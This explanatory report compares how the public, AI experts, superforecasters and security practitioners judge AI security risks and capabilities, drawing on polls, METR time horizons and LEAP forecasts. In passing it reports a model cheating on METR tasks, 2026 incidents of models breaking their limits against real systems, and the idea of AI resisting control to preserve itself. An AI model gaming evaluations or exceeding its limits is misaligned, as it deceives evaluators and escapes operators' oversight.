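# Public and expert expectations of AI security risks, and why beliefs about AI capability fall behind

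## Capability, concern and risk: what is being compared

Criminals and governments can use artificial intelligence (AI) to break into computer networks, run frauds or develop weapons. An AI system can also cause harm by failing inside critical infrastructure or by acting outside the limits its operators set. The size of these security risks depends partly on what AI can do, and people hold very different beliefs about that. Pollsters and forecasting researchers have measured those beliefs for several years, mostly in the United States, and have found that the public worries about AI more than AI experts do but expects it to be less capable.

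In Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, based on 2024 surveys, 51% of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life, compared with 15% of AI experts. Yet only 19% of the public thought AI would drive people around better than human drivers, compared with 51% of the experts. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, skilled forecasters and the US public, shows the same pattern. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (spring 2026), the public was less hopeful than experts about AI's effect on the country, but expected AI to master day-long software tasks in 2037, while the median expert said 2030. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the public, despite its greater concern about AI, put the chance of a major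 AI-caused disaster by 2050 at 35%, while experts put it at 62%.

These findings are compatible because Pew asked people to weigh concern against excitement. An expert who expects both a serious disaster and many medical advances can honestly answer "more excited", while someone who expects neither but dislikes where AI is going can answer "more concerned".

### Four questions about one break-in

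Suppose an AI system breaks into a company's network and takes control of it with no human help. A survey could ask about this in four ways.

1. *Can an AI system do it now?* This is a question about capability: what a system can do when someone uses it well, whether or not anyone has yet used it that way. A test can settle it. For a simulated network the answer is yes, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).
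2. *By what date will an AI system do something harder*, such as the same break-in while an alert security team tries to stop it? The answer is a year, preferably with a range around it.
3. *How likely is a particular harm?* In April 2026 the forecasting group Sentinel gave a 14% chance, with a range of 5% to 25%, that a cyberattack would cause more than $15 billion in damage within a year. (The question covers any attacker, with or without AI.)
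4. *How worried are you?* The answer is "extremely", "very" or "not at all", and no event can prove it wrong.

Capability alone determines very little about risk, because a capable system does no damage until somebody uses it against a real target and the target's defences fail. Risk also depends on the size of the loss as well as its probability. A 14% chance of losing at least $15 billion is an expected loss of at least $2.1 billion. Sentinel's forecasters gave a much smaller chance, 1.6%, to an attack that would cause the S&P 500 share index to fall by at least 27% within ten trading days. The crash is far less likely, but it would be so much more costly that it could easily be the larger risk.

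How much people worry about AI does not necessarily match how capable they think it is. A pensioner who lost her savings to a phone scam that used a cloned voice may fear AI a great deal while doubting that it could take down a power grid. A security engineer may think AI could do so and still not worry much about it.

### Measuring what AI can do

The first two questions need some unit of capability. The most widely used one comes from METR, a research non-profit, and forecasters now answer questions in it. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers first pay professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks against the clock. They then run the AI system six times on each task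 and fit a curve to the results. In its simplest form the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. With b equal to 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is why a system that "can do" four-hour tasks half the time may be dependable only on one-hour tasks.

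People often misread the time horizon. It measures how long a task would take a person, not how long the AI works alone, and AI systems usually finish much faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the odds on each one. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks of about that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The estimates are also imprecise. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. It also found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when the work involved using a computer by sight.

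METR also warns that its current tasks cannot support horizon estimates above 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* attributes this limit to the small number of long tasks, since only 5 of the 228 take a person that long. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks when METR tested it in June 2026. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR endorsed neither figure.

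The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies the method more narrowly, to finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, at 80% success. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on exceeded that trend too. These figures are deliberate underestimates. The institute caps how much text a model may process per task, because without the cap the best models succeed so often that no horizon can be calculated.

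By December 2026 the strongest models could take over a simulated company network from start to finish. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended firm. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra later solved Zero Energy, a newer and harder simulation with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. It also notes that the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. Real attackers have succeeded with less capable AI. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, describes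 a low-skilled attacker who used commercial AI services in February 2026 to get into devices with stolen passwords, and another who used AI agents to test malicious code against security products. Defenders also use AI to search source code for flaws and sift network traffic. GAO found no widely accepted criteria for assessing what generative AI can do for attackers or defenders.

### Who counts as public, expert and superforecaster

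"Experts" can refer to very different people, so it helps to know whom the researchers recruited. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP's three groups as they stood after the first three surveys.

| Group | People | How the researchers chose them | Median time spent per survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 339 | Prominent computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and AI policy researchers | 44 minutes |
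| Superforecasters | 60 | Generalists with top accuracy in earlier forecasting contests, in most cases the best 2% in a given year of a US intelligence-funded tournament | 90 minutes |
| Public | 1,400 | Mostly engaged participants from earlier studies, weighted to match the US population | 29 minutes |

LEAP's public sample is unusual. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 adults from a panel recruited by random sampling of home addresses, whereas most of LEAP's public members had already stuck with demanding research projects lasting weeks. Weighting can correct for differences in age, income or party, but not for that kind of patience. It is somewhat reassuring that Murphy and colleagues found no systematic difference between the more and less accurate public forecasters in how fast they expected progress to be.

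People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that takes catastrophic risk from AI seriously, were over-represented in the expert sample, making up 28% of respondents but 14% of those invited. Staff of the leading AI companies were under-represented, at 8% of respondents and 18% of those invited. Giving these groups more or less weight barely changed the results.

A bigger limitation for security questions is that none of LEAP's four expert categories is cybersecurity or biosecurity. Someone who trains language models knows how fast they improve, but may not know how long a hospital takes to install a software patch, what an intruder does after stealing the first password, or how hard it is to grow a pathogen in a laboratory. Specialists in cybersecurity and biosecurity know these things, but may not have tried a new model for a year. Estimating the chance of an AI-driven attack on a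 hospital requires knowledge of both AI and security, and few people have both.

Expertise can be patchy even within AI. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI professionals and graduate students. All of them knew machine learning algorithms, but 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This basic idea in AI safety research is the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. The safety researchers, however, knew less than their colleagues about some standard machine-learning methods. The percentages are rough because the sample was small, with about one in ten of those contacted replying.

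### Mental models

When people don't know how something works, they rely on a mental model, a simplified picture of it that they use to predict what it will do. For example, someone who thinks a thermostat works like a tap will turn it to maximum to warm the room faster, which makes sense under that model but doesn't work.

Field found two such pictures among AI experts. In one, AI is a controllable tool with no goals of its own, people can switch it off if it misbehaves, and talk of catastrophe is overblown. In the other, AI is an agent that may come to resist control, because drives towards self-preservation emerge as systems become more capable. Experts who hold one of the beliefs in a picture tend to hold the others too. Two experts who agree on what today's models can do may still disagree about the danger, because one thinks it comes only from human misuse or error and the other thinks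 it can also come from the system itself.

Field's least worried respondents were also the least familiar with safety concepts, and he concludes that teaching those concepts would help. It might, but people who already worry about AI have more reason to read the safety literature, and this kind of survey cannot separate the two explanations.

### Reading a forecast

Most of the forecasts in this field are medians. LEAP's researchers typically ask each person for a 50th percentile, which the person thinks the outcome is equally likely to land above or below, a 25th percentile, with a one-in-four chance that the outcome is lower, and a 75th, with a one-in-four chance that it is higher. The researchers then line up everyone's 50th percentiles and report the middle one. So when the Forecasting Research Institute writes that experts expect $70 billion of reported US cybercrime losses in 2031 if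 AI advances rapidly, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more, the first figure is the middle person's best guess and the second describes how unsure the middle person is.

The "median expert" is a different person on each question, and the median can hide much disagreement. If nine experts all say 2030, their median is the same as that of a group in which four say 2027, one says 2030 and four say 2050. In LEAP's early surveys, about half of the variation in expert forecasts came from individual experts' own uncertainty and half from differences between experts.

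A stated range can be checked against what happens. A forecaster is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often things happen. About half of the true answers should then fall between her 25th and 75th percentiles, and events she calls 80% likely should happen about 80% of the time. An overconfident forecaster is more certain than her accuracy warrants, so her ranges miss too often or her probabilities are too close to 0 or 1. A person who is sure that AI cannot do something can be as overconfident as a person who is sure that it can.

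Researchers can test experts for this on questions from their own fields. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed 530 experts' answers to 580 such questions. Combined forecasts were more accurate when they gave more weight to the experts who did well on the tests, so measured performance was a better guide than credentials alone. Forecasts can be well calibrated overall and still be biased on particular subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) summarises a study of about a million resolved forecasts, which found that forecasting platforms generally matched the real frequency of events but were systematically off in some highly consequential areas.

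### Scoring a forecast

Calibration is not enough to make a forecaster useful. If huge cyberattacks happen in one year out of seven, a person who says "14%" every January is perfectly calibrated and never tells anyone which year to prepare for. The usual remedy is the Brier score, which rewards calibration and also rewards telling the dangerous years from the quiet ones. For a single event it is

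(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily and rewards honest forecasts. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p but announces f, her expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). She cannot control the second term, and the first is zero only when f equals p, so shading a forecast to look bold or prudent worsens her expected score.

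AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives examples of how scores compared in the tournament that produced the superforecasters. Someone who says 80% and is right 80% of the time scores 0.16 on the formula above, roughly the middle of that field. Someone who says 93% and is right 93% of the time scores about 0.07, close to the very best. (AI Impacts prints figures twice as large because the tournament's version of the score also adds the error on the event not happening.) Scores are comparable only between people who answered the same questions, since anybody can score well on easy ones.

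A single event tells us little about who is the better forecaster. If one person gave a disaster a 25% chance and another gave it 10%, the first scores better if it happens and the second if it doesn't, though either may have had the better judgment. Telling skill from luck requires comparing their forecasts on many questions whose outcomes are known.

A gap between public and expert opinion does not by itself show that the public is wrong, because expert opinions are forecasts too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 people on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and the specialists did no better overall than the superforecasters, who were generalists. Even the people who build a test can misjudge how long it will last. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*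 (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute, which built Zero Energy, had expected it to hold out "for a lot longer". Each group's beliefs therefore need to be compared with the other groups' beliefs and with what actually happened. The outcome of a forecast about 2050 may not be known for decades, so LEAP's researchers also ask the same people about nearer dates, partly to find out whether short-run accuracy goes with any particular view of the long run.

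## What the public and specialists worry about

The fairest way to test whether the public worries more than experts is to ask both groups the same questions, as Pew Research Center did in the United States and researchers at RWTH Aachen University did in Germany. Both surveys predate the AI models of 2026, so they are better evidence of how the groups differ than of how worried either group is now.

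### The same questions for both groups

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts in summer and autumn 2024. Besides the general question about concern and excitement, it asked how concerned they were about each of several possible harms. The table gives the share who answered "extremely" or "very" concerned.

| Possible harm | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI eliminates jobs | 56% | 25% |
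| People lose human connection | 57% | 37% |
| People get inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Bias in AI | 55% | 55% |

The public was much more worried than the experts about the loss of jobs and human contact, but no more worried about bias or false information. The public was also more worried about two risks closer to security: people using AI to impersonate others, as in voice-cloning scams, and misuse of data. These were among the experts' main worries too. About two-thirds of the experts were highly concerned about impersonation, and six in ten about misuse of data.

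Women in both groups were more concerned than men, but the expert sample's having more men than women explains very little of the gap between experts and the public. Among the experts, 24% of women and 11% of men were more concerned than excited. With equal numbers of each, the expert figure would have been about 18%, still far below the public's 51%.

The public and the experts had similar views on regulation. In both groups, more people feared that the US government would regulate AI too little than feared it would regulate too much. Most also had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively (62% of the public and 53% of the experts) or that companies would develop and use it responsibly (59% and 55%). Among the experts, 60% of those at universities lacked confidence in companies, compared with 39% of those at private businesses. The university experts were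 about as doubtful as the public, so the size of the "expert–public gap" depends partly on how many company employees the pollsters recruit.

The German survey covers security in more detail. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (preprint 2024, final version 2026) compares 1,100 members of the German public with 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany and the Netherlands. Respondents read 71 short statements about what AI will do or be in ten years and rated how likely, how risky, how beneficial, and how good or bad overall each one was. The researchers converted the six-point answer scales to run from −100 to +100, so one step on the original scale equals 40 points.

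| In ten years (statements paraphrased) | Likely: experts | Likely: public | Risky: experts | Risky: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals misuse AI | 91 | 68 | 78 | 68 |
| AI determines warfare | 40 | 24 | 72 | 66 |
| AI supervises our behaviour in public | 71 | 55 | 62 | 46 |
| AI writes news independently | 81 | 56 | 70 | 50 |
| Humans can no longer control AI | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| AI destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
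| AI flies aeroplanes by itself | 45 | 25 | −13 | 37 |
| *Average of all 71 statements* | 25 | 13 | 19 | 35 |

Averaged over all the statements, the public rates risk about 15 points higher than the experts do, which is the usual finding. But the experts give higher ratings for crime, warfare, public surveillance and AI-written news. The differences on crime and warfare are less than a quarter of a step on the original scale, which is too small to be reliable with only 119 experts, so it is safer to say that the groups agree about those two. The experts' ratings are 16 points higher for public surveillance and 20 points higher for AI-written news.

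Much of the public's higher average risk rating comes from uses of AI that the experts regard as close to harmless, such as self-flying aeroplanes, self-driving cars and AI decisions about medical treatment. The experts rated the risk of self-driving cars at −11, and the public rated it at +36. For medical decisions, the experts' rating was +13 and the public's was +46. The public rated most things as fairly risky, whereas the experts' ratings varied more.

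Both the public and the experts thought criminal misuse of AI was a greater risk than losing control of it, but the gap was 34 points among experts and only 11 among the public. The public thought loss of control was more likely than not, while the experts thought it was unlikely.

These ratings are a reasonable measure of concern but a poor measure of risk. Across the 71 statements, how likely people thought something was had almost no relation to how risky they rated it. The correlation was 0.04 among the experts and 0.15 among the public, and neither differed reliably from zero. Both groups rated AI-written news as riskier than AI destroying humanity, which makes no sense if "risky" takes the size of the harm into account. Likelihood doesn't explain it well either, since the ratings follow it so weakly. The researchers think that quick reactions to short statements capture feeling more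 than calculation.

### The American public in autumn 2026

AI security was in the news by the time the next group of pollsters began their survey. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes several reports from July and August 2026 of advanced AI models that had broken through the limits on them and acted against real computer systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute all published accounts of such incidents.

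Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, asked US adults how concerned they were that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. It found that 73% were concerned (38% very and 35% somewhat), while 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. The 73% is not the share who expect AI to threaten humanity, because even someone who thinks there is a 2% chance of human extinction can reasonably be "very concerned" about it.

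The pollsters also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Human misuse was the greater worry for 52%, and autonomous agents for 33%. Another 2% volunteered that there would be no harm, and 12% gave no opinion. In the German ratings, the public also put criminal misuse ahead of loss of control.

Asked about their own day-to-day lives, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good and 34% expected the reverse. The result had barely changed since Quinnipiac asked the same question in March. The summer's incidents do not seem to have changed how people expected AI to affect their daily lives, though they may have changed people's fears about AI in general.

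CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published on 18 September 2026, also found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They were hopeful that AI could help science but worried that it could hurt jobs. They wanted companies to slow AI development but not stop it.

The clearest figure on hacking comes from an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults, which ran from 9 to 13 October and had a margin of error of two percentage points. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026) reports that 73% saw a high risk that AI would lead to hacking into secure systems, more than the 65% who feared significant job losses. Only a third thought AI would make everyday tasks simpler, and only 20% thought it would increase productivity.

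Opinion in that poll varied by age and party. Overall, 57% thought AI was bad for society, compared with 65% of people under 30 and 53% of those aged 40 and over. Among Democrats, 63% thought AI was bad for society, while 51% of Republicans thought it was good.

In early October, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The poll was run by AP-NORC, a joint research centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. That answer shows disapproval of the pace, but not how fast people think AI is moving. A question in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March survey with the same title as the September one, came nearer to measuring that. A slight majority said AI was developing faster than they had expected, so by their own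 account their earlier picture of AI had been out of date.

In a September Quinnipiac poll that offered four options for what US companies should do, 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% chose to slow down. In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. This result is more informative than the 91% who thought it important to have "guardrails", because the question about standards mentioned a drawback and supporting "guardrails" doesn't commit anyone to a specific policy. The poll also found that 74% had little or no trust in AI companies' leaders.

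### What national security practitioners rank first

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years, including in the Defense Department, the State Department and the intelligence agencies. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked them to rank the three biggest threats from AI to US national security. The figures below are the percentages of practitioners who ranked each threat in their top three.

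- Adversaries misusing AI, for instance to make biological or cyber weapons: 72%
- Automated disinformation and manipulation of public narratives: 51%
- Cybersecurity weaknesses in AI systems themselves: 39%
- Humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems: 39%

Practitioners thus put misuse by people ahead of problems caused by AI itself, as the American public did in September and both German groups did earlier. Disinformation came second. False information was also a leading worry for the public and AI experts in Pew's survey.

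The 42 practitioners with relevant experience who answered the survey's cybersecurity questions worried mainly about a larger supply of familiar attacks. They rated five things that AI might do for attackers. Finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks ranked highest, with 52% calling it a critical risk and 90% calling it critical or high. AI-assisted social engineering, which means tricking people into handing over money or access, came next, with 35% calling it critical. Only 23% said the same of wholly new kinds of attack. Asked about the main challenges ahead, the practitioners most often picked attacks that come faster than defenders can respond (70%) and tools that let less skilled people take part in attacks (68%).

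They were also unsure whether people could bring a misbehaving system back under control. When asked about an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace, none were highly confident that its operators could regain control, and 28% were somewhat confident. About a quarter were not confident or thought it might be impossible, and nearly half said it depended entirely on how the system was built. The survey closed six days before OpenAI published its account of one of the summer's incidents, so the same people might well be less confident now.

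Only 25 people answered the questions on chemical and biological weapons, so each person counts for four percentage points. 64% were very or extremely concerned that AI would make it harder to keep peaceful biological research from also being used for weapons, and 41% had the same level of concern about chemistry. In this field, 52% thought AI favoured attackers and 12% thought it favoured defenders.

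When asked in an open survey question for the most significant gap in the national security community's understanding of AI, many practitioners replied that the government has too few technical staff to assess AI systems and so has to take companies' word for what the systems can do. One wrote that the government had "no independent capacity for evaluation". Another said that policymakers were badly equipped to "separate promotional hype from technical reality".

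Practitioners disagreed about whether this leads officials to overestimate or underestimate AI. Many thought that the government underestimates how quickly AI is improving ("We are fighting the war of 2023 still"). Others complained that companies promise everything and deliver models that fail in security work. One believed that leaders made both mistakes, overestimating what AI can do soon and underestimating how hard it is to build into military equipment. Officials who cannot test a model have no good way of knowing which mistake they are making. That may be why 74% of practitioners rated model testing and evaluation as an effective protection against catastrophic risk, more than any other measure on the list. The public similarly supports independent safety standards.

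These 111 people probably don't represent the national security world very well. The researchers found them through professional contacts, asked them to suggest others, and paid each one $150. About 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample may contain too many people who consider AI important. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on the most advanced AI, funded the survey. The survey report describes the 42 people who answered the cyber questions as mostly "cybersecurity experts", but only 16% of the whole sample, or about 18 people, listed cybersecurity among their main areas of expertise. More than half listed technology or technology policy.

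### Does the public worry more?

The public worries more than specialists do about AI in general, but this mostly doesn't hold for security risks. In 2024 the American public was much more concerned about AI than AI experts were, and the German public rated the average AI scenario as riskier than German and Dutch academics did. But both groups in the German study gave criminal misuse and warfare high risk ratings, and the experts' ratings were, if anything, higher.

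Hacking allows the most direct comparison between the public and specialists in 2026 because the two surveys used similar language. Among the American public, 73% saw a "high risk" of AI-enabled hacking, while 90% of the practitioners who answered the cyber questions called AI-assisted discovery and use of software flaws a "high" or "critical" risk. The 17-point difference is not a meaningful measure of how far their views differ, because only 42 practitioners answered and they were rating a narrower, more technical danger. Still, the results suggest that specialists share the public's concern about hacking.

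Security specialists seem to worry more than AI researchers, though the comparison is uncertain because none of these surveys gave both groups the same questions. The AI academics in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* thought it fairly likely that AI would improve people's security (46 on the scale from −100 to +100) and prevent crimes (39), and were much more hopeful than the public about both. The American practitioners also expected AI to help defenders, with 88% of those in the cyber part predicting significant or even transformational gains. But 57% thought that AI would tilt the balance towards attackers in the near term. AI researchers may reasonably see a tool that finds software flaws as a way to fix them, while security specialists who have waited months for a hospital to install a fix may think first about attackers finding and using the flaw.

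The difference between the two kinds of specialist could be real but smaller than the older German answers suggest, for two reasons. First, the academics answered at least 16 months before the practitioners, and AI became far better at hacking in that time, so AI experts may have caught up since. Second, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by researchers at MIT in which 272 AI experts named national security and information among the three sectors most vulnerable to AI risk over the next five years.

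The public does seem more cautious than practitioners about the speed of development. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 77% of Americans wanted companies to stop or slow down. Of the practitioners, 32% leaned towards safety over speed, 29% leaned towards speed and 38% chose a balance between the two. Some of this difference probably comes from the "balanced" option, which appeals to anyone who does not want to take a side. But many practitioners also see AI as a contest with China, in which slowing down has a disadvantage that ordinary citizens may not consider.

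### How the form of the question changes the answer

Comparisons of these surveys need to account for how the questions were asked. In September 2026, most Americans told CBS News that they worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but only 33% in the Quinnipiac poll that month chose autonomous agents as the greater of two concerns. Both results can be true because people can report worrying about every danger when asked about each one separately, whereas a question that makes them choose between two dangers doesn't record their worry about the other. The Quinnipiac result therefore doesn't show that only a third of Americans fear rogue AI.

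Rankings have the same effect, and they also favor broad answers. The practitioners' first choice, adversarial misuse, covered both biological weapons and cyberattacks, so people who feared either could pick it. If the researchers had listed the two separately, both might have fallen short of 72%. Disinformation had its own option, even though adversaries produce much of it.

The same people can look more or less united depending on how they are asked. The practitioners could choose several government functions that stood to gain most from AI, and 78% chose cybersecurity and defence. When they had to divide 100 points of funding among six combinations of AI with other technologies, they gave the one with software and cybersecurity an average of 22 points, compared with about 17 if they had divided the points equally. The two questions are not identical, but the funding answers suggest a mild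 preference for cybersecurity rather than the overwhelming priority suggested by the 78% figure.

A list also reminds people of dangers they might not have thought of. The 73% who saw a high risk of hacking were answering a pollster who had brought it up, so the figure doesn't show how many would have mentioned hacking unprompted. Open questions avoid this problem, but people answering them leave out things they consider too obvious to mention. When Pew Research Center interviewed AI experts in depth about their concerns, the themes included privacy and misinformation. These were the concerns that came to mind first, and the experts may also have worried about cyberattacks.

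In the practitioners' survey, respondents given a list of gaps in the country's defences against AI threats most often picked slow response (59%), legal and regulatory frameworks (48%) and coordination between government and business (38%). In answer to an open question about understanding AI, they wrote at length about missing technical expertise and the lack of independent testing. Some of the difference comes from the subject rather than the question format, since the list was about defending against threats. The open answers are good evidence that some practitioners hold a view, but weak evidence of how many do, because answering was optional and the researchers used language models to help find themes before reading the answers in full.

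The order of the answers also matters. People who read a list on a screen tend to favour the options near the top, partly because they stop reading carefully once they find an acceptable one. Suppose that coming first in a list of six options adds six points to an option's share. If everyone sees the same order, one option gets all six points. If a computer shuffles the list for each person, every option comes first about a sixth of the time and gains about one point, so the comparison stays fair. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 adults about the information people follow, the pollsters took the usual precautions of putting the topics in random order and reversing the answer scale for half of the sample.

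One question can affect how people answer the next, and shuffling a list does not prevent this. A person who has just said that AI might threaten human survival may be more likely to demand safety standards, if only to be consistent. To check for this, pollsters have to ask some people the questions in a different order and compare the results.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues did not randomise the order of their answer options, which they list among the survey's limitations. The order probably does not explain their main result, since adversarial misuse led disinformation by 21 points, which would be a very large effect for list position alone. But a different order could easily have put either of the two threats that tied at 39% ahead of the other.

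## What each group expects AI to do

Most of the polls so far measured how people feel about AI. LEAP's researchers instead ask AI experts, superforecasters and the public the same questions about the future. The answers are dates, dollar amounts and probabilities, which can later be checked against events.

### How LEAP works

Since June 2025 the panel has answered five or six questions roughly once a month, and Murphy and colleagues plan to continue for at least three years. Each question comes with background information, recent figures where these exist, and the exact rule the researchers will use to decide the answer. Respondents give reasons along with their numerical forecasts. Experts earn about $167 per survey, superforecasters $83 and members of the public $8. Accurate forecasters can also win prizes, under scoring rules that, like the Brier score, reward honest answers. These prizes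 can do little to encourage accuracy on questions about 2050, because the answers won't be known for decades.

The researchers invited about 2,600 members of the public who had worked on their earlier projects through CloudResearch Connect, an online platform for paid studies. Too few Republicans over 50 and people with only a high-school education responded, so the researchers recruited more of both. They then weighted the answers. For example, if half of the country but only a third of the sample never went to college, each of those people would count as 1.5 people and everyone else as 0.75. Correcting for education can make the sample's ages less representative, so the researchers adjusted for age, gender, race, income, education and party in turn, and repeated the cycle until the sample matched the US population on all six.

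Some of the questions are conditional. The researchers ask what would happen if AI progress up to 2030 were slow and AI became a capable assistant to human workers, and what would happen if progress were rapid and AI could match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. This lets people who disagree about how fast AI will improve compare their views on what rapid improvement would lead to. A world with rapid AI progress would differ in other ways too (it might be richer and spend more on security, for example), so the difference between someone's two answers is not purely the effect of AI.

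### The pace of progress

In spring 2026, LEAP's researchers asked when an AI model would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours on METR's software tasks. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

The three groups made similar forecasts for the near future. For the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 3 hours for the public, 3.4 for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, a range that one model had already reached before the survey closed. Increasing the horizon from any of these medians to eight hours takes less than one and a half doublings. The superforecasters' medians imply that this would take about two years, the experts' about four and the public's about eleven. The AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every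 4.7 months. Hacking is only one kind of software work, and the medians for two questions need not come from the same person, but all three groups seem to have expected much slower progress than that.

When this forecast resolves also depends on METR. On the simplest version of METR's curve, a model with an 80% horizon of eight hours has a 50% horizon of 32 hours, but METR says its current tasks don't support estimates beyond 16 hours. Someone may have to write longer tasks before anyone can say that an AI system has passed the eight-hour mark.

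The three groups' forecasts fell in the same order for another milestone. ForecastBench tests how accurately AI systems predict events, with superforecasters' results from 2024 as the human standard. LEAP's fifth wave, published on 23 February 2026 and apparently the one that the Forecasting Research Institute describes as covering security and geopolitics, included a question about when AI would beat that standard. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the median forecasts as 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. AI systems had probably matched the standard by July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

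Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to calling the superforecasters "bullish" about AI, because many of those who gave early dates also wrote that the milestone would mean little. They noted that many of the test's questions concern weather, sport and finance, where AI systems benefit from plentiful data, and that with several systems taking the test every two weeks, one might pass by luck. The company has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is a good one. People who agree on when AI will pass this test, or complete the eight-hour tasks, can still disagree about what it will then be able to do.

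The public also expects slower progress than experts do in areas well beyond software. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's 2025 post launching the panel's results, reported that the public's median forecast implied less progress than the experts' in 71% of comparisons, more in 21% and about the same in 9%. The public expected self-driving cars to provide 12% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, while experts expected 20%. On some questions, the public expected faster progress. In a later wave, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the researchers asked when three companies with five or fewer employees would each be worth at least $10 billion. The public's median was 2031, a year earlier than the experts' and two years earlier than the superforecasters'.

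The medians differ, but the two groups' predictions overlap so much that a person's group is a poor guide to what they expect. Based on the figures that Murphy and colleagues give for the first three waves, a randomly chosen expert would predict faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58 times out of 100.

### The chance of a major harm

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the researchers asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 35% for the public, 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters.

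The institute also asked when such an event would happen, assuming it did. Both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives only a rough estimate, but it suggests that superforecasters saw about a 35% chance of a major harm by 2035. The public gave the same odds of one by 2050.

The two thresholds are very different in size. A single plane or train crash can kill 50 people, but $100 billion is nearly five times the total cybercrime losses that people reported to the FBI in 2025. Somebody who imagines a faulty signalling system will therefore give a higher probability than somebody who imagines a war with machines, even if both have the same opinion of AI. This could explain some of the gap between the public and the other groups, since more experienced forecasters are more likely to check what would meet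 the thresholds.

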